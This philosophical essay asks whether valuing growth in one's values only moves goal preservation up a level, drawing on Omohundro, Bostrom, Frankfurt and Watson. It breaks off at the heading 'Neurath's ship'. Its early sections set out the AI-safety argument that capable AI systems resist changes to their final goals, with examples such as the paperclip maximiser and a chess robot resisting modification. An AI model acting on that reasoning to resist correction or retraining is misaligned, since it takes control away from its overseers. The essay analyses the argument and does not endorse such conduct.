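# Whether valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level

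## Why agents are said to protect their goals, and the reply from growth

An agent engages in goal preservation when it acts to keep its own final values from changing. An agent is anything that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve what it values. People are agents, and for this argument, so are sufficiently capable machines. A final value is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it values only as a means. A man who saves money to travel, and travels because he loves seeing new places, values the money instrumentally and the new places finally. Much of the literature uses "goals" where philosophers would use "values", but the difference matters little here.

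Since the late 2000s, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that nearly every agent has a reason to protect its final values, whatever they are. One reply is that some people want their values to improve and therefore want them to change. According to a rejoinder called the relocation charge, these people still protect their standard of what counts as an improvement, so goal preservation has only moved up a level.

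### The argument for goal preservation

An agent has no reason to protect an instrumental value that no longer serves its final goals. A traveller who values money only as a way to see the world can stop caring about it, and lose nothing, if he finds a way to travel for free. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restricts the argument for goal preservation to final goals because an intelligent agent will constantly drop and replace its subgoals as it learns more.

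1. What an agent does in the future depends on the values it has in the future.
2. If its final values change, its later actions will therefore aim at something other than what it values now.
3. An agent that is deciding now ranks possible futures by the values it has now.
4. By that ranking, a future in which its later self aims at something else usually comes out worse than a future in which its later self still aims at the same thing.
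5. So the agent usually has a reason, now, to prevent its final values from changing.

Keeping a value is a means to getting the thing valued, just as keeping one's tools sharp is. None of these steps assumes that the agent is fond of its values or prefers to stay the same.

The computer scientist Omohundro established the argument in the study of AI with *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008). He argued that almost all self-improving systems will come to protect their utility functions, though some exceptional systems will want to modify theirs. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published talk on the paper, he imagined a malicious arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had cared about. An agent can resist even a mild change. In *Rational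 agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom later named the tendency "goal-content integrity". The idea is still standard, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists it among four sub-goals to expect of any efficient goal-directed system.

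The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine of superhuman intelligence whose one final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, works through what happens when something prompts this machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and because it has not yet changed its goal, that criterion is the number of paperclips. It therefore considers whether keeping the paperclip goal or switching to ecosystems would produce more paperclips, and in most situations keeping the goal wins. Even if the machine understands the case for ecosystems better than any human ecologist does, that case will not persuade it, because it judges every proposed goal by how many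 paperclips would result.

The fourth and fifth steps need the word "usually", because an agent can sometimes serve its current goal best by changing it. Häggström himself gives an example in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and tells it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing would leave more paperclips, so the maximiser has reason to give up its goal. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts a new final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trust it and do business with it.

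In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the general claim, assuming we know nothing about an agent's desires and can treat them as drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds a modest bias towards preserving desires. The agent is more likely to choose the preserving act than if it picked at random from its options, but it can still be more likely than not to choose something else. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on the agent foreseeing the effects of changing itself and judging them by its current utility function. So the argument gives a wide range of agents a defeasible reason to preserve their goals, which is about what Omohundro and Bostrom claimed.

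### The reply from growth

The argument applies to people too. Erratio, a user of the forum LessWrong, describes a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leave his other values unchanged. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want his future self to do something he now finds unacceptable. Most people would refuse for the same reason.

But most people do not treat every change in their values as they would treat the murder pill. A woman of thirty, for example, may know that she is selfish. She puts her own comfort ahead of almost everything, and she values it for its own sake. She also hopes to become less selfish, and would be sorry to learn that at fifty she will care about exactly the same things in the same proportions. She may act on this hope by taking on work that she expects will make her care about strangers, or by spending time with people kinder than she is.

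The fourth step of the argument fails for her, at least for some changes. By her current values, which include the hope, the future in which her values stay the same is the worse one. She values the improvement of her own values, and an agent with such a "growth value" seems to have a reason to let its values change.

Bostrom includes this possibility among the situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. He also discusses a prospective parent who does not now value the future child for its own sake, and may not even like children, but who expects to come to value the child and goes ahead. He offers two possible explanations. The parent may place a final value on coming to care about someone in this way, which would be a value about values. Or the parent may want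 the experience and social role of parenthood, and accept the change in values as part of the package. The second explanation has little to do with growth, because the parent accepts the change to get something they already want, much as the maximiser gives something up to get its mountain of paperclips.

Some apparent growth is also only discovery. Bostrom notes that people often do not know exactly what their final values are, and they naturally want their beliefs about those values to change as they learn. If the woman of thirty turns out to have cared about strangers all along, but habit hid this from her, then she has corrected a mistake about herself and her values have not changed. It would be hard to explain every case this way, because she can be right about what she values today and still wish that she valued something else.

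Häggström is less impressed by human flexibility. He suggests that people try out one life goal after another because they lack a clear view of what their final goals are, if they have any, so their changeability is a symptom of confusion rather than a sign of superior intelligence. That seems a fair description of much human drifting, but it fits less well when someone sees a definite fault in themselves and takes steps to correct it. Häggström's own example of a person with something like the maximiser's steadfastness is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to buy his next shot. Few people would want the addict to keep that goal for longer, and quite possibly he does not want to keep it himself.

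### The relocation charge

The woman would welcome only some changes to her values. She may well take a pill that would make her generous, but she would refuse one that would make her cruel, just as Gandhi refuses his, though it would change her values no less. She must be judging the changes by some standard, and that standard is her criterion of improvement.

Now suppose her criterion changed, and she came to count ruthlessness as an improvement. She would then try to become ruthless. By her present criterion that is a dreadful prospect, so she has a reason now to prevent it. This is the same five-step argument as before, with "criterion of improvement" in place of "final values". According to the relocation charge, then, the agent in the reply from growth still practises goal preservation, but at one level higher.

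Häggström makes something close to the charge in an exchange he reports with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors. Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view, recognise by some more fundamental measure of value that ecosystems matter more, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would show that paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it came across a goal that was worthier by such-and-such a measure, and then to pursue that one. The apparent change of goal is then a stage in the pursuit of a single goal that never changed. A contributor to *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, an online discussion, makes the same argument about an agent that is to make cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on, which the contributor calls a "single unchanging goal".

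### What "merely" runs together

The view that valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level combines three claims: that something in the agent stays fixed, that the agent has reason to defend it, and that defending it amounts to the goal preservation Omohundro and Bostrom described. Some of these claims can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the rest.

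Whether anything stays fixed is harder to settle than the exchange with Lindenfors suggests, because any history of changing goals can be redescribed as one long goal with dates or conditions in it. Even a person who wants a new thing every morning for no reason would then have a single lifelong goal made up of all those mornings. If "something stays fixed" is true of that person too, we learn nothing about people who grow by saying it of them. The claim would matter if the agent actually used some standard and kept using it after the values beneath it had gone. Häggström also admits that his answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of the paperclip kind, which is part of the theory he is defending. That assumption might be false if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

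In an online discussion of goal preservation, one commenter suggested that people's values change but rest on fundamental beliefs that do not, such as "I want my values to be consistent". The philosopher Rhys Southan replied that a person could have that goal and later decide that consistency does not matter in itself. Southan's case seems possible, because a person must hold a standard while using it but may give it up later.

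Even a standard that lasted a lifetime might last without any help. Most people who keep their accents for decades do so without trying. An agent has reason to *defend* its standard only if changing it would make things worse as judged by that standard, and this is not true of every standard. Gallow gives an example in which an agent's only goal is to push the left button as often as possible, but pushing it changes the agent's goal to pushing the right button, and pushing the right button changes the goal back. The agent judges by its present goal throughout its deliberation, so it should push left, even though doing so will change its goal. It has a definite standard but no reason to preserve it.

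Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires any agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to one's ends. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time the failure occurs, it no longer has that goal. A critic replied with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished, but she does not press it. The critic argues that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and chooses something she knows will prevent it.

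The critic seems to have the stronger argument, provided that Marian wants a blue wall and not just success at whatever she happens to be aiming at. The relocation charge can hold even if the paper's conclusion is right. Southan grants that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually useful for achieving it. That is enough for the charge, which requires only that the woman of thirty have a reason to protect her criterion, whether or not it would be irrational to let it lapse.

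If she does guard it, she still behaves very differently from the chess robot. The robot resists even a small addition to its goals, such as checkers. She is ready to give up her love of comfort, and perhaps in time most of what she now cares about, so long as the change passes her test. She can be persuaded by an argument that changing would make her a better person, while a paperclip maximiser can be persuaded only by the prospect of more paperclips. These differences matter because Omohundro put forward the original argument as a warning about how machines would behave.

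The differences shrink, however, as the criterion for improvement gets more specific. A man might value growth but count as improvement only what makes him more devoted to chess. He would gladly give up his interest in music, his friendships and his scruples, but he would resist a change toward checkers as stubbornly as the robot would.

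## Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires and Watson's regress objection

The relocation charge puts the criterion of improvement one level higher than the values it judges. This assumes that an agent's values come in levels. It also suggests that the higher ones count for more, so that an agent whose top level stays the same has not really changed. Harry Frankfurt gave the picture of levels its standard form in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), and Gary Watson attacked it in "Free Agency" (1975). Both essays appear in *Free Will*, an anthology Watson edited (Watson 1982). Frankfurt wanted to know what makes a creature a person and what it is for a person's will to be free, while Watson wanted to know how an action can be intentional and still not be free. Neither was writing about growth, but their dispute bears on how much it matters if something at the top stays fixed.

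### Orders of desire

In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. He uses "want" broadly, so someone can want a thing without feeling anything, without knowing it, or while also wanting the opposite. He reserves "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. A man who longs to give up smoking but lights a cigarette wants both to quit and to smoke, but his will is to smoke.

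People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats narcotics addicts and wants to crave the drug himself, because he thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. But he does not want to take the drug, and he might sensibly make sure he could not take it even if the craving came. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. The second man has a second-order volition, a desire that a certain desire be one's will.

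For Frankfurt, only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. Wantons, in his view, include all nonhuman animals that have desires, very young children, and perhaps some adults. A wanton may reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it, although in a plain sense the craving is his. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat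 for him. In Frankfurt's terms, the unwilling addict has identified himself with one of his desires and withdrawn from the other by forming a second-order volition.

Of the addicts in the essay, the willing addict most resembles the agents Omohundro and Bostrom described. He is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. This is goal preservation, but it does not seem to rest on Omohundro's means-end reasoning, because the addict likes being someone who craves the drug and is not just securing his future supply.

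Frankfurt later made this kind of self-maintenance part of caring about anything. *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) contrasts caring with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb, which a person would not mind losing. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, at least until he has got it, and will try to refresh the desire if it weakens. On this view, anyone who cares about anything is already disposed to some goal preservation, whether or not he has ever thought about how his future desires will affect his future actions.

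Second-order volitions need not be wise or good. Frankfurt says in a footnote that they are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously and without a thought for morality. So a desire about one's own desires is not necessarily a growth value. The willing addict, for example, wants to go on desiring the drug.

### Where a growth value fits

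Suppose the woman of thirty who loves her comfort and hopes to become less selfish already feels some concern for strangers, but too little to get her out of the house on a wet Saturday. She wants that concern to move her to act, which is what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The relocation charge then means that her desires have the same structure as the paperclip maximiser's, one level up. The maximiser has a first-order goal and a second-order desire to keep it, which it has only because keeping the goal leads to more paperclips. The woman has a second-order final value and, if the charge is right, a third-order desire to keep that value because keeping it leads to more improvement.

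Growth does not always fit Frankfurt's account. According to his essay, a person who wants a certain desire to be his will must already have that desire. The man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate, for example, already wants to concentrate to some extent. But people who hope for better values often lack those values, and the woman may at present feel no concern for strangers at all. The physician also wants a desire he lacks, but he wants only to experience it and takes care that it will never govern what he does, whereas the woman wants the concern she hopes for to guide her actions.

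She may not know which desires she wants to have. Someone can feel that the way she lives is somehow small without being able to say what a larger life would contain. "I want to want X" does not describe her, because she cannot say what X is.

In a footnote, Frankfurt describes a case closer to hers. Suppose A admires B so much that he wants whatever moves B to move him too. A does not know what B wants, so he cannot have chosen B's desires one by one, and he may have no desires like them. He identifies the desires he wants by the description "whatever moves B". Frankfurt called such cases non-standard and left open whether they are real exceptions to his claim that a person must already have the desire he wants to be his will.

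A growth value is often a desire of this sort, with "whatever a better person would want" in place of "whatever moves B", which is how someone can aim at values that she neither has nor can name. A defender of the relocation charge should point out that A could replace every one of his first-order desires in becoming like B and still be following the same description. But A might not keep following it. If B turned cruel, A would find out whether he wanted to be like B no matter how B changed, or had admired B all along for being good. If he then stopped following B, "whatever moves B" was never his real criterion, and he had been using B as a guide to something else.

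The levels are also harder to separate than they appear in the charge. The woman may notice that she wants to be kind mostly because she wants people to admire her, and wish that she wanted it for a better reason. That wish is a third-order desire, because it is about a second-order one. Yet it seems to be part of the same general hope of becoming a better person that makes her want to care less about comfort. A single growth value can therefore concern things at several levels, which makes it hard to say which level goal preservation has moved up to.

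### Adding contenders

Frankfurt wanted the hierarchy to explain how one desire can be more truly a person's own than another. The unwilling addict has both a craving and a desire to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain. Frankfurt explains this by a higher-order desire. Watson asks why the higher-order desire should settle which desire is more the addict's own. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring which of them prevails.

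Suppose the unwilling addict, who already wants his desire to refrain to win, also has a second-order desire for his craving to win, because he admires people who let themselves go. He now has four desires, two about the drug and two about which of those should win. If he does not care which second-order desire prevails, he is in the same position as the wanton addict, who does not care whether his craving or his aversion wins. A third-order desire favoring one of them would add a fifth desire. Watson points out that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them a special place.

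Frankfurt anticipated something like this objection. In 1971 he allowed that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from continuing it obsessively. But he thought a person could stop non-arbitrarily by identifying himself decisively with a first-order desire, because that commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If we ask the man at his desk whether he wants to want to concentrate on his work, he can properly reply that the question does not arise. Frankfurt thought it made little difference whether we say that the commitment creates an endless series of confirming desires or that it makes questions about higher-order desires pointless.

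Watson found this answer either lame or self-defeating. If being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, the stopping place is arbitrary. If it means something more, then the commitment explains what makes a desire the person's own, and the desire's level in the hierarchy adds nothing. A person could just as well commit himself directly to a course of action, such as staying off the drug, without forming any desire about his desires.

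The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, adds that nobody can simply decide whether questions remain about a matter. If a commitment is suspect or badly thought out, a discerning observer will still see the problem, however firmly the person has made up his mind. A desire does not gain authority because he ran out of stamina and stopped there. Frankfurt could answer that he was trying to explain what makes a desire someone's own, and that people have plenty of foolish commitments that are entirely their own. That is a fair reply, but the hierarchy then adds little to the explanation, because a person can be just as firmly and foolishly committed to a first-order desire.

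A higher-order desire may even exist because of the desire it is about. In *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, the political theorist Christian Rostbøll (2004) suggests that the willing addict may believe he has freely endorsed his craving when in fact he came to endorse it because he could not resist it. Watson raises a similar worry in his introduction to the anthology about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth to like their place in it. They might have second-order volitions and act on them without difficulty.

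Growth values are open to the same doubt. A cult member may sincerely hope to become more obedient, work hard at it, and count every loss of independence as an improvement. His hope is of a higher order than the longing for independence he is trying to get rid of. It would be strange to conclude from this that the hope, rather than the longing, expresses who he really is.

So a desire has no authority merely because it is higher-order, which makes the relocation charge somewhat less appealing. Suppose the woman feels only a faint hope of becoming less selfish on Sunday evenings, and her love of comfort overrides it for the rest of the week. If she lost that hope, she would hardly have lost the core of herself. Her first-order desires can also give her a motive for goal preservation. Her love of comfort gives her a reason to prefer a future in which she has stopped hoping to improve, because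 she would spend fewer wet Saturdays helping strangers. The argument for goal preservation therefore applies to the comfort as much as to the hope, and each gives her some reason to get rid of the other. Which one she ends up protecting will depend on how strong they are and which one she plans by, not on which one is second-order.

### Wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt kept trying to answer the objection for two decades, and Rostbøll traces his attempts through two later essays. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that being of a higher order is not enough to give a desire authority. His unwilling addict has a volition that conflicts with what he does. Frankfurt now noticed that a person's higher-order volitions can also conflict with one another, and then no one can say which side is his. A wholehearted person has no conflict of this second kind.

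Frankfurt now located identification in a decision, and he compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone can check his answer as many times as he likes, but at some point he may adopt it without reservation, believing that further accurate checks would always confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary, because he has no conflict or doubt left for another check to resolve. Frankfurt thought that a person who decides for one of his desires in this way makes it fully his own, and to that extent makes himself.

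The comparison with arithmetic makes decisions about desires look better grounded than they are. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone commits to it, and the person checking it relies on rules of arithmetic that he is not checking. It is much less clear what a second look at a desire would confirm. A man who keeps asking himself whether he wants ambition to rule his life may keep getting the same answer because he is ambitious.

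According to lecture notes on Frankfurt from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person checking a sum may stop for different reasons. He may judge that no further check would ever turn up a mistake, or he may decide that he has checked enough while still thinking he might have reason to revise the answer one day. A person who values growth can hardly make the first judgement about her present values, since she expects to find faults in some of them. But she can decide that they are good enough to act on for now.

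In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt gave up the view that identification is a decision. People sometimes make decisions they never identify with, as when a son resolves to take over the family firm and finds that his heart is not in it. Frankfurt now held that a person is wholehearted when he is satisfied with his desires, and he described satisfaction as "simply having no interest in making changes". A person can be satisfied without thinking, adopting or accepting anything. Because satisfaction is not a further desire or decision, nobody has to ask whether the person identifies with it in turn, and the regress does not start. The satisfied person may even know that he could improve his condition with no net loss, and not care. In his lectures of 2004, Frankfurt still recommended something similar, which he found in Spinoza and called acquiescence to oneself. He allowed that people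 can accept their motives in "weary resignation" as well as with approval.

The satisfied person seems hard to distinguish from a wanton, since neither does anything about his desires or is troubled by them. Frankfurt's defence was that the satisfied person's lack of interest comes from understanding and evaluating his own condition, whereas a wanton never examines his. Rostbøll replies that nobody can evaluate himself without taking some stance on what he finds, and that Frankfurt introduced satisfaction to avoid requiring such a stance.

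That may be too quick. A cook who tastes the soup and adds no salt leaves it alone because of how it tastes, and she need not also form a desire to leave it alone. In the same way, someone might look over his desires and feel no urge to change them. If so, satisfaction does end the series of desires. But it still would not give his desires any authority, because a person may lack the urge to change out of laziness, or because a craving has worn down his resistance. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) therefore treats the endless series and the question of authority as separate problems, and reports that some critics think Frankfurt solved the first but not the second.

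Rostbøll proposes asking how the person came to be satisfied. He borrows conditions from the philosopher Richard Double, including that the person knows his own mind, is willing to examine his desires critically, and can act on his conclusions. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, also thinks Frankfurt's satisfaction account fails, because it tries to settle which desires a person identifies with by his attitudes towards them.

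### Can someone who values growth be satisfied?

The woman of thirty seems unable to be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, because to value growth is to have an interest in making changes, and satisfaction is the lack of that interest. Frankfurt called satisfaction a state of the entire psychic system, so she will be unsatisfied for as long as she sees a fault in herself, and her will may never be fully her own. This would be an odd result for someone who knows what is wrong with her and is doing something about it, especially as the willing addict could easily count as satisfied.

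Frankfurt's account can be read more generously, because he also required a more particular kind of satisfaction, which is satisfaction with the higher-order desire that endorses a first-order one. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan reads his account of free will this way, using examples from a past as an addicted smoker. On this reading, a smoker has free will if she manages to act on her considered desire not to smoke, even while the impulse to smoke keeps returning. She must be clearly committed at the higher level and act on that commitment, but her first-order desires may still conflict. The woman of thirty can likewise be thoroughly dissatisfied with her love of comfort while having no interest in changing her hope of outgrowing it.

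That is probably true of many people who are trying to improve, and it sounds like the relocation charge in Frankfurt's vocabulary. But being satisfied with a desire is not the same as protecting it. Someone with no interest in changing her hope may have no interest in keeping it either, and might let it fade. The charge requires her to have something more like what Frankfurt called caring, which includes wanting to go on wanting. If she cares about becoming better, she will be alarmed to find the hope fading and will try to revive it.

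A harder case is someone who suspects that her idea of improvement is itself mistaken. Her parents taught her that self-denial is the mark of a good person. She has lived by that, and now half believes it has only made her hard on herself and everyone else. She has an interest in changing her criterion as well as her desires, so she is not satisfied even at the upper level. Frankfurt would say that people who are not wholehearted are ambivalent. But an ambivalent person is torn between conflicting desires, and she may only doubt her ideal without having a rival one. In the meantime she can keep using her criterion, as someone can keep using a total he suspects is slightly off. She is not a wanton, because she cares a good deal about which desires move her.

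### Values as judgements of worth

Watson wanted to do without the hierarchy of desires. He drew on Plato to distinguish valuing from desiring. David Hume thought that reason helps a person get what she wants but does not determine what she wants. Plato thought that reason is itself a source of motivation, because to judge something good is already to want it to some degree. Many desires do not come from such a judgement. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. They see no value in doing these things, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

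Two people can want the same thing, one because he thinks it good and the other only on impulse, so Watson did not distinguish values from mere desires by what they are for. One man may choose celibacy because he thinks a life without sex is worth more, though he thinks sex is worth something. Another may think his sexual desires are the work of the devil. If both abstain, only the first gives up something he considers good. Expressing a desire in moral language does not make it a value either. Someone with a strict upbringing may still recoil from divorce, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while seeing no reason to stay married. Criteria of improvement can mislead in the same way, since what feels to a person like her standard of a good life may be left over from her childhood.

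Watson took an agent's values to be the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He called these values her valuational system. Together with her factual beliefs, they yield her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system, in his terms, is the set of things that actually move her to act, and she acts freely to the extent that the two systems agree. Watson also held that nobody can step back from all her values at once, since she would have none left to judge them by.

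On this account, most practical judgements are first-order. People usually ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they want to act on. Once someone judges a course of action worth taking, her reasons for that judgement also give her a reason to want to act on the corresponding desire. This want is a second-order volition, but it comes from the judgement, as does any authority it has.

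If Watson is right, we need to describe the woman of thirty differently. She may judge, in a cool moment, that her comfort is not worth what she spends on it. In Watson's sense, she then already values generosity more than comfort, though her desires do not yet match. She hopes to be moved by values she already has and means to keep. Much of what people call growth is like this, and the relocation charge easily applies to it.

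But sometimes the judgements themselves change. Watson observed that people often come to value courses of action they had never wanted before. A man who has never thought about the old might spend a month looking after a sick neighbour and come to judge that the work is worth doing, without consulting any desire about his desires. If he used a standard, he applied it to the work rather than to his own values, so the standard was not a level above those values.

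These judgements are first-order, so they don't start a hierarchy of desires, but Piper still doubts that Watson has escaped the regress. Watson's account stops at the ends that define a defensible life. Piper agrees that an end needs no further justification if it really is rationally defensible, but calling an end defensible does not make it so. Watson does not explain to whom a life must be defensible, or under what conditions. Until he does, Piper sees nothing to stop a person whose favourite activity is howling at the moon from offering that as the point of his life.

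Piper is right that Watson gives no test for telling good values from bad ones. Watson may not need one for his purpose, which was to explain why a kleptomaniac is less free than an ordinary thief. That only requires knowing whether the desire to steal operates independently of what the person thinks worth doing, however misguided that opinion may be. Someone who hopes to improve needs more than Watson offers, because she wants to know whether the things she thinks worth doing really are worth doing.

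Michael Bratman's response stays closer to Frankfurt's. *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (Bratman 2009) begins from Frankfurt's claim that the notion of identification is fundamental to any philosophy of mind and action. This is a striking claim, since some standard theories of action use only belief, desire and the action itself. Bratman proposes that to identify with a desire is, at bottom, to decide to treat it as giving one a reason, and then to do so in reasoning, planning and acting. The woman might go on wanting comfort for years, but she can decide to give no weight to being more comfortable at home when she plans her weekends, and then plan accordingly.

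Frankfurt's own view moved in a similar direction. According to Frankfurt, a desire by itself gives a person a problem rather than a reason. The person must decide whether to give the desire a place among his priorities or shut it out. Frankfurt imagines unexpectedly finding in himself a desire to kill his beloved son. He denies that he would have even a weak reason to do so, because he does not accept the desire as one of his goals.

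Bratman's proposal answers Watson's objection better than an appeal to decisiveness does, because a decision about what to count as a reason changes how a person deliberates, whereas one more desire may only give her one more thing to weigh. It also implies that an attitude's level in the hierarchy explains very little of its influence. The woman's decision to ignore her comfort shapes her life because she sticks to it when she plans. If she stopped sticking to it, it would lose that influence, even though it was a decision about her desires.

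It does not answer the worry about the cult member, who may also have decided which of his desires to count as reasons and stuck to that decision. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt and Bratman as "structural" theorists and others, such as Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, as "procedural" ones, and presents the two approaches as different responses to the regress. Broadly, a structural theorist looks at how a person's attitudes fit together, and a procedural theorist looks at the process behind them. The woman's attitudes and the cult member's may fit together in the same way, so if her hope of improving is more truly her own than his, the difference probably lies in how each came by it.

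### Authority and criteria

Watson's regress is a regress of authority. We ask which of a person's desires has the authority to count as what she herself wants, and if we answer by citing a further desire, we can ask the same question about that one. A regress of criteria begins when she asks whether a change in her values would be for the better. She needs a standard to answer, and if she then asks whether that standard is a good one, she needs some standard to judge that too.

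Stopping one of these regresses does not stop the other. Suppose the cult member becomes entirely wholehearted through careful reflection that nobody manipulated. Little doubt then remains that the ideal of obedience is his own, but it is just as open a question as before whether he is improving as he grows more obedient. Even if Frankfurt's replies to Watson all succeed, they address only the question of authority.

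In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt described a regress of criteria that arises when we ask how anyone can tell what is important. A thing is important only if it makes a difference, and since some differences are trivial, the difference must itself be important. To know whether the thing is important, a person must already know how to tell whether the difference is important, and so on without end. Frankfurt concluded that judgements of importance must rest on a fact about the person, namely what she already cares about, rather than on further judgements of importance. He argued that someone who suspended all her convictions and tried to work out from a neutral position what to care about could not begin.

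This gives the relocation charge better support than the picture of levels does, because it implies that a person who judges a change in her values must rely on something she already cares about. That need not be a principle about her own values, and she may rely on something else next year. Frankfurt's favourite example is parents' love for their children. Parents often love a child without having chosen to, and usually not because they have judged it to be exceptionally valuable. Once they love the child, its good gives them reasons they did not have before. A year after a daughter's birth, Bostrom's prospective parent may find that they must now judge every proposed change in values by what it would mean for the girl.

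## The argument that improvement needs a fixed criterion

The relocation charge depends on the claim that people care about something that never changes. This may seem to follow if people can judge a change in their values only by something they already care about. A defender of the charge can argue for the claim as follows.

1. To value improvement in one's values is to count some changes in them as better and others as worse.
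2. To tell the better changes from the worse ones, an agent needs a criterion.
3. A change to the criterion can itself be for the better or the worse, so an agent that considers such a change must judge it, and needs a criterion for that too.
4. So there is some criterion that the agent never opens to change.

The first premise is hard to deny, since someone who welcomed every change in her values equally would value novelty rather than growth. The second is plausible as long as a criterion doesn't have to be a formula. Piano teachers can often hear that a pupil has improved before they can say what is different, and a person's sense of which changes make her better may be just as hard to put into words.

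The third premise covers only the changes that an agent considers. A long illness, or ten years among cynical colleagues, can alter someone's idea of a good person without her deciding to change it. No argument of this kind could rule out such changes, so the conclusion has to mean that the agent has some criterion that she never deliberately revises.

Watson gives a reason to accept the premise for the changes a person does consider. He held that a person can disown one set of ends only from the standpoint of another set that she does not disown. The woman whose parents taught her to admire self-denial may reject that ideal because it has made her hard on her children, and when she does, she is relying on her concern for them. Later she may doubt that concern as well, perhaps because it has made her overprotective, but to do so she will need to rely on something else she values.

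Nothing in this requires her always to rely on the same end. Watson himself warned that a person who needs some standpoint need not have only one, and that she may have conflicts she cannot resolve. He suspected that someone split badly enough between standpoints has none at all, but people who simply care about several things are not split in that way. The woman can use her concern for her children to correct her ideal of self-denial, and years later use what remains of the ideal to correct the way she dotes on them.

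### Some standard each time, or one standard every time

The conclusion therefore goes beyond the premises. If *t* stands for a revision and *S* for a standard, the premises support only the first of these two statements, and the conclusion needs the second:

- For every revision *t*, there is some standard *S* in use at *t* (∀*t* ∃*S*).
- There is some standard *S* in use at every revision *t* (∃*S* ∀*t*).

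Logicians call the move from the first statement to the second a quantifier shift, after the quantifiers "every" and "some". Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, illustrates the mistake with fathers: every father has a child, but there is no child that every father has. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused Aristotle of making this mistake about people's ends. She read him as arguing that because every chain of means and ends must stop somewhere, there is somewhere all the chains stop. The *Nicomachean Ethics* opens by calling the good "that at which all things aim", and Green defends Aristotle by taking "the good" here to mean goodness in general, which is related to particular goods as colour is to red. A defender of the relocation charge could similarly say that only a general idea of improvement lasts, but how much the agent then keeps depends on what that idea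 contains.

Suppose a girl grows up believing that a good person does what her church teaches (*S*<sub>0</sub>). Her church teaches that people must follow their own consciences, even against the clergy, so she comes to believe that a good person follows her own conscience (*S*<sub>1</sub>). Some years later, judging by her conscience, she decides that she has thought too much about her own purity and too little about what happens to other people. She then adopts the standard that a good person does whatever most helps those her actions affect (*S*<sub>2</sub>).

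She used *S*<sub>0</sub> to approve *S*<sub>1</sub>, and *S*<sub>1</sub> to approve *S*<sub>2</sub>. She had a standard at each revision, but a different one each time, and she has since given up both. The case assumes that someone can use a standard to approve its replacement without contradicting herself, and the three premises don't rule this out.

The defender might say that she has followed one standard all along, namely "judge by whatever standard I now hold". But someone who went from kindness to cruelty could say the same, and that standard could not have helped her decide anything. Her standards do form a regress, since she judged each one by the one before it. But the regress runs back through time rather than up through levels to a single standard that governs them all, and it ends in childhood with a standard she never chose.

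### Neurath's ship

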